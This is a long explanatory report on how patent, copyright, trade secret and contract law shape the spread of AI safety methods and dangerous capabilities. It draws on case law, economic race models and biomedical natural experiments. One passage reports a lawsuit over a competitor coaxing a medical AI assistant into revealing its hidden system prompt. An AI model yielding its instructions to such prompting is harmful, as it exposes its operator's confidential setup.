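# Intellectual property law and the spread of AI safety methods and dangerous AI capabilities

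## What intellectual property law protects in an AI system

Intellectual property law gives people and companies control over intangible things such as inventions, texts, formulas and collections of data. The branches that matter most to AI developers are patents, copyright and trade secrets. Developers also use contracts, which can cover things that these branches miss.

All of these affect diffusion, the spread of a technique or capability from its first holder to others. What spreads in AI includes dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could contribute to severe harm, such as building cyberattacks or helping to make weapons. It also includes safety methods, which are the training methods, filters and tests that make a system less likely to cause harm. The ordinary rules of patent, copyright and trade secret law apply equally to both, so a right strong enough to slow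 the spread of one can also slow the spread of the other.

Congress has passed no intellectual property statute for AI, so American courts and agencies apply the general rules, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners.

### Patent, copyright, trade secret, contract

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. The inventor applies to the patent office, where an examiner checks that the invention is of a kind the law allows patents on, is new, and would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The application must also teach such a person how to make the invention work. It can become public as soon as 18 months after filing, and the patent usually runs for 20 years from the filing date. Anyone who makes, uses, sells or imports the invention without permission infringes.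 Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes infringement as strict liability, meaning that intent does not matter, with few defenses. An engineer who uses a patented method without permission infringes even if they worked it out alone, without ever seeing the patent, or learned it by taking a product apart.

AI patents vary in how much they teach readers. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's internal tribunal, rejected the claims in *Ex parte Allen*, where the applicant had disclosed neither the algorithm nor how it generated its scores. The board upheld the claims in *Ex parte Kirti*, where the applicant had identified the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training procedure. No rule requires an applicant to hand over the training data, so a reader learns the procedure and the kind of data it needs without getting the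 data itself.

Copyright covers original works of authorship in a fixed form, including computer code. Protection is automatic and doesn't require publication, though an American owner generally has to register a work before suing over it. It lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or 95 or 120 years for works made for hire. Infringement requires copying, so someone who independently writes similar code has a defense. Copyright protects expression, not algorithms, training techniques or model architectures, so a programmer can read a paper about a training technique and write new code for it without the copyright owner's permission.

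A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to register or publish it, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. Misappropriation means getting the information by improper means or using it in violation of a duty of confidence. A rival may lawfully develop the same information independently or reverse engineer it by studying a legitimately obtained product. Sprankling describes a rival who does either as functionally a co-owner.

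A contract binds only the people who accept it. The parties choose what it covers, what it forbids, and how long it lasts. AI companies rely on confidentiality clauses with staff, licenses for people who download a model, and terms of service for people who use a hosted model. How far courts will enforce the download licenses is contested.

A dispute over a medical chatbot shows the practical difference between trade secret and contract protection. In June 2025, OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Doximity, for coaxing OpenEvidence's AI assistant into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. The defendants replied that nothing can be secret if anyone can get it by asking. According to the law firm Steptoe, OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, while its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. No court has decided in that case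 whether such prompting is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

### The limits on patenting machine learning

Patents are the only one of the four that can stop someone who invents the same thing independently, so the rules on what can be patented are especially important. American courts refuse patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Since the Supreme Court decided *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), they have applied a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls, are directed to an abstract idea. If they are, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that makes them significantly more than the idea itself. Software often fails because its inventive part tends to look like mathematics.

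The leading ruling on machine learning patents is *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. Recentive owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to draw up network maps, which determine what each local television station broadcasts. Judge Dyk's opinion, reproduced in full in the appendix to Recentive's later request for Supreme Court review (Guy, Stavinoha, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*), relied on Recentive's concessions. The company agreed that it was not claiming machine learning itself and that any such model needs iterative training. The patents also allowed "any suitable machine learning technique". The court concluded that they covered only the idea of using known tools in a new setting, and that doing a human job faster did not make this idea eligible for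 a patent. It limited its holding to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing any improvement in the models. The Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in July 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December (IPWatchdog (2025), *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*).

Recentive's lawyer told the judges that claiming a better algorithm would have raised a different problem, since they might have called it a claim on mathematics. Crouch (2025), in *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas*, noted that the court did not decide whether new machine learning algorithms can be protected.

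The patent office took up that question five months later in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The application came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and traces back to a January 2019 filing, according to Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI-Related Inventions*. It covers a way of training one model on a series of tasks. A model that learns a new task ordinarily loses some of its skill at earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method adjusts the model's parameters to suit the new task while protecting its performance on the old one. A review panel that included the office's director agreed that the claims recited mathematics but still found them eligible, because the application described an improvement in how the model itself operates (it keeps earlier knowledge, needs less storage and simplifies the system) and the claims included the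 step that produces the improvement. The office made the decision binding on its own examiners and tribunals in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the examiners' manual.

Two things limit *Desjardins*. The panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out, so the decision did not by itself give DeepMind a patent. Judges also owe no deference to the patent office's guidance. The Federal Circuit then went the other way in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, where on July 7, 2026 it threw out two patents on using a "deep learning device" to assess orthodontic aligners from patients' photographs. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labeled dental images, which the judges treated as a conventional part of machine learning. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine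 Learning* interprets the decision as extending *Recentive* to image analysis, but the ruling is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels.

None of these cases ruled on an AI safety method, but they suggest how one would fare. A new training procedure that changes how a model behaves resembles the invention in *Desjardins* if the claims spell out the mechanism. A filter that is a standard classifier trained on examples of harmful text is closer to the dental patents. The nearest precedents are in computer security. Kim's examples of eligible inventions include a method of virus scanning (*Finjan v. Blue Coat*) and a method of detecting suspicious activity by analyzing network traffic (*SRI v. Cisco*). In another case, the claims to an email filter failed because they left out the features that were supposed to make it better.

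Developers who cannot count on getting a patent have a reason to keep their techniques secret. Recentive's lawyers made this argument to the Supreme Court, quoting IBM's statement that uncertainty over patent eligibility would force it to "rely more on trade secret and copyright protection". They were arguing for a client, but independent lawyers see the same incentive. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the patent law blog Written Description, lists doubtful eligibility among the reasons to prefer secrecy for AI, along with the ease of hiding a model's workings and the wish to avoid publishing them. If they are right, the eligibility rules leave more techniques free for anyone to use but also give inventors less reason to reveal them.

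### Works without a human author

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make a model behave as it does. They are usually the most valuable thing an AI company owns, but neither copyright nor patent law suits them well. Copyright in the United States requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this requirement by trying to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he credited entirely to his AI system. The Copyright Office refused, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

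How much human input copyright requires is unsettled. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result, though users can own what they add to it. Jason Allen is challenging that view in a Colorado court. According to the law firm McBrayer, he argues that he used over 600 prompts to make one image, which the office refused three times to register. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in late May 2026.

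A similar argument applies to weights. An engineer chooses the data and the training procedure, but an automatic process sets the numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a European analysis, adds that weights are numerical values with no text in any programming language. It also gives the counterargument that copyright covers compiled software, which is also numbers that no human can read. Chambers reports that, as of mid-2026, no American decision had squarely established copyright in weights. Patents are no more promising, since bare numbers are not a process, a machine, a manufactured article or a composition of matter. Europe, unlike the United States, has a separate right in databases, based on the investment made in assembling them, which might conceivably cover weights.

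In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the Federal Circuit held that an inventor under patent law must be a natural person, so a method that an AI system devises with no significant human contribution is unpatentable. Trade secret law has no such rule, and Sprankling concludes that such an invention falls into the public domain unless someone keeps it secret.

Other people's copyrights also matter to AI developers, because writers keep their rights in the books and articles in a training set. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying, but that downloading pirated copies for a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. Rulings like this can raise the price of training data for any developer within reach of an American court, but they do not restrict the training technique.

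The table applies the four kinds of protection to five parts of an AI system.

| | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Unlikely: bare numbers fit no patentable category | Unlikely: an automatic process, with no human author, sets the numbers | Yes, while the developer keeps them private | Yes, against people who accept a license or confidentiality clause |
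| Training methods | Possible if the claims contain a specific improvement to the model (*Desjardins*); no for known methods in a new field (*Recentive*) | Only for the code and the written description, since methods lie outside copyright | Yes, until the method becomes generally known | Yes, against staff and partners who agreed to confidentiality |
| Training data | Unlikely: data as such fit no patentable category | Thin: an original selection or arrangement qualifies, facts do not, and outside authors own their own texts | Yes, for private datasets; this is the main protection in practice | Yes, through data licenses and access terms |
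| Model outputs | Only where an output contributes to an invention that a human conceived | Not for purely machine-made material; yes for a person's own edits and arrangement | Possible for outputs that stay in-house; weak for anything the public can see | Yes: terms of service can restrict what users do with outputs |
| Safety methods | Possible for a specific technical mechanism; doubtful for a standard classifier trained on new examples | Only for the code of a filter or the wording of a test | Yes for unpublished filters and tests; weak if users can extract them by simple prompting | Yes, against outside testers and users who accept the terms |

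### Six routes by which techniques spread

An AI technique or capability can spread through publication, released weights, hired staff, theft, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) or independent discovery. Each route involves different intellectual property rights.

Publication ends any trade secret in what it reveals, and copyright then covers only the wording and the code. A patent is the only way for the inventor to keep control of a published method. But the patent document is also public, so people who do not fear a lawsuit can learn the method from it as easily as anyone else.

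An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Releasing the weights ends their secrecy, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects them, so the developer's control over later users depends mostly on the license. Other people may also have claims over the model. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), a judge refused to dismiss a copyright case against a company that had downloaded and used a model someone else had trained, because there was enough evidence that the model still contained protected material. The Copyright Office agreed with that reasoning, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A different judge had earlier called the theory that a model is itself an infringing work "nonsensical".

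When an employee changes jobs, trade secret law and the confidentiality clause both apply to what the old employer kept secret, which can include negative know-how, the knowledge of what failed. Trade secret law also clearly covers theft, and copyright covers any stolen code. Either claim needs a defendant a court can reach, and courts generally can't reach a foreign intelligence service.

Guan argues in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that distillation strains all four kinds of protection. Developers tend to fall back on their terms of service.

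Only a patent protects a method against independent discovery. Trade secret law permits independent discovery, copyright does not cover methods, and a contract does not bind outsiders. Even a valid patent may be hard to enforce, because training happens on private computers, and Barnes & Thornburg ask how a patent owner would detect infringement there. Written Description cites the lawyer Ken Corsello's argument that if an algorithm is obscure enough to qualify as a trade secret, a rival's use of it is probably too obscure to catch. A second laboratory that independently develops the same method, whether for a dangerous capability or a safeguard, can in practice use it unless the first laboratory holds a patent and can prove the method was used in the second's training run.

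## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory predicts that an exclusive right over a technique has three effects. It gives people more reason to invent, because they can charge for the result. It reduces use, because some potential users won't pay the price. It also changes how much outsiders learn, since inventors who patent a technique must disclose details they might have kept secret, while those who rely on trade secrecy withhold details they might have published. Whether ownership makes the world safer depends on the size of each effect and on whether more or fewer people should use the technique.

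### Incentive, use and disclosure

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why the incentive to produce information conflicts with the price that would best spread it. Information is costly to discover but nearly free to pass on, so society gets the most from it when everyone can use it at no charge. But then the producer earns nothing from it. Patents and secrecy let the inventor earn something, but the better they work, the more people go without the information.

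Arrow also described a problem with selling secrets. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A laboratory trying to sell an unpatented method for filtering dangerous requests would face this problem. With a patent, it could show the method openly and still sue anyone who used it without permission.

Kenneth Arrow expected a free market to spend too little on research, especially basic research, whose results are mostly used in other research. Much AI safety work is of this kind. He proposed that governments and other bodies that don't seek a profit fund research.

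Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, studied how long a patent should last. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the model from his 1969 book in simple terms. A firm pursues a project if the chance of success, times the expected years of monopoly, times the yearly profit, at least covers the cost. Suppose a project costs $60 million, has a 50% chance of success and would then earn $10 million a year. The firm needs 12 years of monopoly to break even, so it proceeds under a 20-year patent but not under a 10-year one. The longer term brings society this invention, but it also adds ten years of high prices on every invention that a 10-year patent would have been enough to pay for.

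The years of monopoly in this formula are the patent term or the useful life of the invention, whichever is shorter. AI methods can become obsolete quickly. If a training method is useful for five years, a 20-year patent covers its whole useful life, and the public can use it for free only after it is obsolete.

Setting the patent term well requires knowing how much extra research a longer patent produces. Budish and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this. Studies of Japan's 1988 patent reforms, of drug patent laws in 26 countries and of patent changes in 60 countries found no measurable rise in research by domestic firms. This may be because firms invent for a world market, so one country's law makes little difference to them. Budish and colleagues roughly estimated from cancer drug trials that an extra year of patent life raises research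 investment by 7 to 24%, but this assumes that patents explain all of an effect that has other plausible causes.

They also suggest that longer patent terms might suit disease prevention, if firms capture less of the social value of prevention than of treatment. AI safety methods look similar, since much of their benefit goes to outsiders. But they also count the harm from high prices while the patent lasts, and that harm is large when each person who goes without the invention endangers others.

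*A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* challenges Nordhaus's assumption that inventions arrive at a fixed time. If an extra year of patent term brings an invention forward by two years, the public gets the invention two years sooner and the patent expires one year sooner. Beyond a certain term, the usual trade-off between encouraging invention and delaying expiry returns. Earlier invention is beneficial for a safety method but harmful for a dangerous capability.

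Most inventions build on earlier ones. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Scotchmer, 1991) argued that the literature on patents had mostly neglected this. Suppose a follow-on invention would earn 100 and cost 60 to develop. If the owner of the original patent waits until the 60 is spent and then demands half the earnings, the second inventor loses 10. An inventor who expects this won't start. The two could agree on a split beforehand, but they would first have to find each other and agree on the value of an invention that doesn't exist yet. The anticommons hypothesis is that when a project needs licenses from many owners, the combined royalties can make it unprofitable.

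Gallini's survey of patent economics gives the opposing argument, that patents lead inventors to reveal things they would otherwise keep secret, which anyone may use after the patent expires. This is a gain only if the inventor would have kept the invention secret without a patent. Many safety researchers publish anyway, and a patent on their work would add a price without adding any disclosure. It could even delay the paper, since inventors who want patents in Europe generally have to file before they publish.

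### A worked example

Suppose 100 developers could use a safety method that costs nothing to copy. The values they place on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer that doesn't adopt it imposes a harm of 30 on outsiders.

At a price of zero, all 100 developers adopt the method and outsiders suffer no harm. The average value is 50, so the developers gain 5,000 in total. If the method has an owner who charges a single price *p*, the owner sells to 100 − *p* developers and earns *p*(100 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 50. Half the developers adopt and the owner collects 2,500. The other half valued the method at 25 on average, so 1,250 of private value is lost. Outsiders bear 1,500 of harm, which the owner has no reason to consider because outsiders aren't customers.

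All this assumes that the method exists either way. If nobody would have invented it without a patent, the right comparison is with a world in which all 100 developers go without:

| | Developers adopting | Value to developers and owner | Harm to outsiders | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented and free | 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Invented and patented, price 50 | 50 | 3,750 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
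| Never invented | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | −3,000 |

The patent leaves society 2,750 worse off if the method would have appeared anyway and 5,250 better off if not. Leaving aside the cost of the research, the patent is worth having when the chance of someone inventing the method without one is below about 66%. Arrow's remedy, in which the government pays the inventor the 2,500 that the patent would earn and gives the method away, does better than either granting a patent or not, and would achieve the outcome in the top row of the table.

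If the owner is itself an AI company, it may also suffer when a competitor causes a disaster, for instance through new regulation or lost public trust. If it bore the entire harm of 30 per non-adopter, its best price would fall from 50 to 35, and 65 developers would adopt, more than before but still well short of all of them.

Safety methods also tend to have drawbacks, such as making a model slower or less helpful, which people in the field call the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who split one budget between safety and performance, and a royalty on safety methods makes the safety part more expensive. If using the method costs each developer in the example 20, net values run from −20 to 80, and only 80 developers adopt even when the method is free. An owner would charge 40, and only 40 would adopt. Getting everyone to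 adopt would take a subsidy of up to 20 per developer, which is worth paying because each adoption prevents a harm of 30.

Lower use of a dangerous technique is desirable, but a royalty reduces use only among people whom a court can reach. Suppose 100 people would use the technique and 60 of them are beyond the law's reach, because they are anonymous, criminal or in a country that won't enforce the patent. A royalty that halves use among the other 40 cuts total use by only 20% and raises the share of users beyond the law's reach from 60% to 75%. If each of those users is three times as dangerous as a lawful user, the total danger falls by only 9%.

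Publishing the patent could cancel even that reduction. If 20 more people beyond the law's reach learned the technique from it and used it, total use would return to 100. And if nobody would have invented the technique without the prospect of a patent, the patent has added 80 users.

### Racing to be first

The example leaves out competition between developers, who may cut corners on safety to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each of several teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own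 AI works and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if another team's does, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. These figures come from putting a maximum capability of 2 into the model's formulas:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
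| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks with safety if that capability is low. When all capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety if a rival is close behind. In the public case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

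Exclusive rights affect both numbers in that fraction, the lead and the enmity. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 in a race with an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20% risk of disaster. If a key technique leaks and halves the lead, the risk rises to 60%. Patents or secrecy that preserve a lead can therefore let the leader be more careful. But if the winner can use its patents to shut the losers out, losing becomes worse and enmity rises, and doubling the enmity raises the risk as much as halving the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this contest for the prize from two other causes of racing, which are impatience and each laboratory's disregard for the risk it imposes on others. Stronger exclusive rights would mainly intensify the contest.

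In most versions of the model, fewer teams means less risk, which favors limiting dangerous techniques to a few teams. Arrow showed, however, that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry, because the monopolist already earns a profit without the invention. A field with one or two laboratories might race less but also invent fewer safety methods.

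Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the better team doesn't always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. When decisiveness is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, as it usually is for bitter rivals in the earlier model. When it is low, public knowledge is safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. In their main simulation, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. They suggest that early research, when nobody is sure what will work, is less decisive than the final stage.

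The missile race of the 1950s is one example of the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without showing it, and American officials, believing they were behind, built as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among players in an experiment, where those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

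In both models, the teams choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the risk is high enough, selfish firms hold back and let safety catch up. Secrecy makes this harder because a firm that can hide its internal models until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more from cheating.

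Their other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a similar result for firms that can stop for good. If each learns too late that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But transparency doesn't always help, because when firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

The economic models reach different conclusions about whether secrecy is dangerous, mainly because only some of them let rivals react to one another. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the economic models with repeated choices seem more realistic. They provide an argument against letting companies keep their capabilities secret, but not for publishing techniques. Trade secret law allows a company to disclose how capable its internal models are without explaining how it built them. A patent,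 by contrast, explains a technique but reveals little about the current state of the owner's models.

### Sharing safety methods

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies a single safety threshold to both firms, which in effect assumes that they share their safety knowledge. No one owns a safety method or charges for it. Under that assumption, faster safety progress makes restraint easier. Suppose that racing at the same pace raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that any capability above the threshold carries a constant disaster risk. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, mutual restraint requires a disaster risk of at least 5% a year. If it advances at 80% of top speed, 2% is enough. A royalty that kept one firm from using the best safety methods would presumably raise that minimum.

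Sharing safety methods may not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, addresses a related concern. If every company gets a cheap new way to align its models, each could use it to reduce risk, or keep the old level of risk and spend the savings on performance. If a method halves the risk per release but companies release twice as many models at that lower risk, the public is no safer.

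Emery-Xu and colleagues see room for agreements in which a leader shares technology with a country that is far behind, in exchange for that country staying out of the race. Exclusive rights could help, because such a deal works better if the leader controls something worth sharing. For companies, competition law is an additional obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI laboratories worry about antitrust scrutiny if they work with competitors on safety, and it recommends that governments create specific ways for them to do so.

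### Changing the order of inventions

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 that governments and funders try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, speeding up those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. This policy is known as differential technology development. A safeguard does more good if it exists before the danger does. The race models lend the policy some support. Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research toward approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster safety progress favors restraint.

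Applied to intellectual property, the principle would mean making safety methods cheap or free and restricting dangerous ones. The worked example supports free safety methods, provided that someone pays for the research. The case for using patents to hold back dangerous techniques is weaker, because a patent also rewards the person who invents the technique. Refusing patents on dangerous techniques would remove that reward, but it would also remove the only intellectual property right that can be enforced against people who invent the same technique independently.

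Techniques are also hard to sort into safety methods and dangerous capabilities. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents but also makes the model more useful to criminals. The ordinary tests for a patent don't require an examiner to decide which of these effects matters more.

Some people have proposed slowing the whole field by buying up AI patents and refusing to license them. This avoids the sorting problem, but in the worked example, an owner who refused every request would stop the 40 lawful users and leave the other 60 unaffected.

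## Natural experiments in genetics and medicine

Economists can't test the theory by assigning owners to inventions at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event or rule changes who controls some inventions but not others like them. Genetics and medicine supply many of the best natural experiments, because public databases link each gene, laboratory mouse or drug to the later papers, tests and sales that depend on it. Most of these studies measure follow-on research, meaning later work that builds on a discovery. A few measure how quickly a finished product reaches the people who need it.

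### The anticommons hypothesis

In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg published *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* in *Science*. Universities and biotechnology companies had begun to patent gene fragments and laboratory tools, and Heller and Eisenberg worried that a scientist who needed many of them at once would face an anticommons, a resource that people tend to underuse because it has many owners who can each refuse permission. It is the reverse of a commons, which people tend to overuse because nobody can keep others out.

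Fewer developers adopt a method when several owners hold its patents and set royalties separately. In the previous section's worked example, a single owner charged 50 and half of the 100 developers adopted the method. Now suppose the method needs patents from *n* different owners. If their royalties add up to *R*, then 100 − *R* developers adopt. An owner who raises its royalty also drives away the other owners' customers, but it considers only its own revenue, which is highest when its royalty equals 100 − *R*. Summing over all the owners gives *R* = 100*n*/(*n* + 1). With two owners, the total price is 67 and a third of the developers adopt. With five, it is 83 and only 17 adopt. The owners also earn less, since two of them together collect about 2,220, while one would have collected 2,500. If they pooled their patents and charged a single price of 50, both they and the users would gain.

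This arithmetic assumes that people look up the patents they need and pay for them, but biomedical scientists mostly didn't. John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed 70 scientists, managers and patent lawyers for a 2003 study, and almost none could name a worthwhile project that patents on research tools had stopped. Some bought licenses or invented around the patent. Others went abroad, used public tools, or infringed because they expected that nobody would sue a university laboratory.

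Walsh, Cohen and Charlene Cho then surveyed about 400 academic biomedical researchers and published the results in 2005. About 1% reported that someone else's patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project for that reason. Few regularly checked for patents. Physical materials caused much more trouble. Other laboratories refused nearly one in five of the researchers' requests for cell lines, animals or unpublished data.

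The main weakness of such surveys is that people can report only the obstacles they noticed. A scientist who avoided a crowded area years earlier, or never thought of a project because the tool for it was unavailable, has nothing to report.

Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?*, used citation records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to study 169 discoveries that were both published in a journal and patented. The article usually comes out years before the patent is granted, so for a while other scientists can use the discovery with no patent in force. Murray and Stern compared how often scientists cited each article before and after the grant, with articles on unpatented discoveries from the same journal as controls. Citations fell by 9 to 17% after the grant, and the decline grew with time and was sharpest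 for articles by public-sector authors.

Murray and Stern called the effect modest. Noonan (2009), a patent lawyer, took their paper as another demonstration that the anticommons idea has little merit. That goes too far, since the paper did find a loss of around a tenth of later citations, but this is far from the gridlock that Heller and Eisenberg feared. The result is limited because all the articles come from one journal and citations are an imperfect measure of use. Some scientists may have kept using a discovery but stopped citing it once a patent existed.

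### Opening access to patented mice

Laboratory mice provide a stronger test because access to them changed abruptly. In the 1980s, biologists developed several ways to engineer mice for research. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene, OncoMice carry an inserted gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a gene in a single tissue. Patents covered all three techniques. The University of Utah never enforced its knock-out patent, and a nonprofit repository, the Jackson Laboratory, sold the mice at about cost. The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two techniques and required a license. Its terms included yearly reports on experiments, limits on sharing mice with colleagues, and "reach-through" rights to a share of revenue from any commercial product that came out of the research.

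Many academics refused to sign. The director of the Jackson Laboratory announced in 1992 that he would distribute OncoMice without a license, but through 1998 no open repository supplied Cre-lox mice. A scientist who wanted one had to get it informally from a colleague, often in exchange for co-authorship, or spend at least 18 months making a new one.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, eventually negotiated better terms with DuPont. NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) took effect on July 1 of that year and covered Cre-lox mice. A year later, NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* did the same for OncoMice, while letting DuPont keep charging for commercial uses. Academic researchers got a free license with no reach-through rights, and the Jackson Laboratory could supply the mice.

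In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) studied how this affected later research by tracing citations through 2006 to 2,171 articles that each introduced a new mouse. Of these, 28 described Cre-lox mice and 102 described OncoMice. The other 2,041, on knock-out mice and natural mutants, served as the comparison group because nothing had changed for those mice. Before the agreements, citation rates for the DuPont-controlled mice and the knock-outs were statistically indistinguishable. Afterward, annual citations to the DuPont-controlled mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison group. The rise was 22% in the first three years counted and 43% after that.

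Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was not statistically significant. In the journal version of the paper, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also report that opening access did not reduce the number of new engineered mice. If weaker control had discouraged inventors, one would expect that number to have fallen.

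Citations rose by 47% for DuPont's Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, and by 27% for its OncoMice, which the Jackson Laboratory had been shipping in defiance of the patent. This fits the survey finding that getting the material mattered more than having legal permission to use it. But the agreements changed the price, the contract and the supply of mice at once, so the study can't separate their effects. The Cre-lox figure also rests on only 28 articles.

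The study also provides little evidence about companies. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), a companion paper by the same team, found no apparent change in company patenting on Cre-lox mice after the agreement, which did not cover commercial use.

### Celera's contracts

The sequencing of the human genome is a cleaner case, in which the owner relied on a contract instead of a patent. Sequencing a gene means reading the order of its chemical letters. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began this work in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, began a rival effort in 1999 and published its draft in 2001. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

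For up to two years, some genes were available only from Celera. Anyone could look at the data for free after agreeing not to sell or redistribute it, and academics could use it in noncommercial research and publish what they found. Pharmaceutical companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a separate license. Customers knew that the same data would soon be free, but according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

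*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) examines whether these terms slowed later work on the genes they covered. Williams identified 1,682 Celera genes, about 6% of all known genes, and compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. The last column of the table adjusts for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, a rough measure of how promising the gene already looked.

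| Outcome by 2009 | Public genes | Celera genes | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 2.12 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 56.3% | 40.1% | 16.2 points | 15.8 points |
| A well-established link | 7.3% | 4.6% | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 5.4% | 3.0% | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |

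The adjustment matters because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with a less promising set. Allowing for this removes over 60% of the gap in papers. Using the raw gaps, Williams calculated that there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests by 2009 if Celera's genes had matched the public ones. Using the adjusted gaps gives closer to 550 papers and 24 tests.

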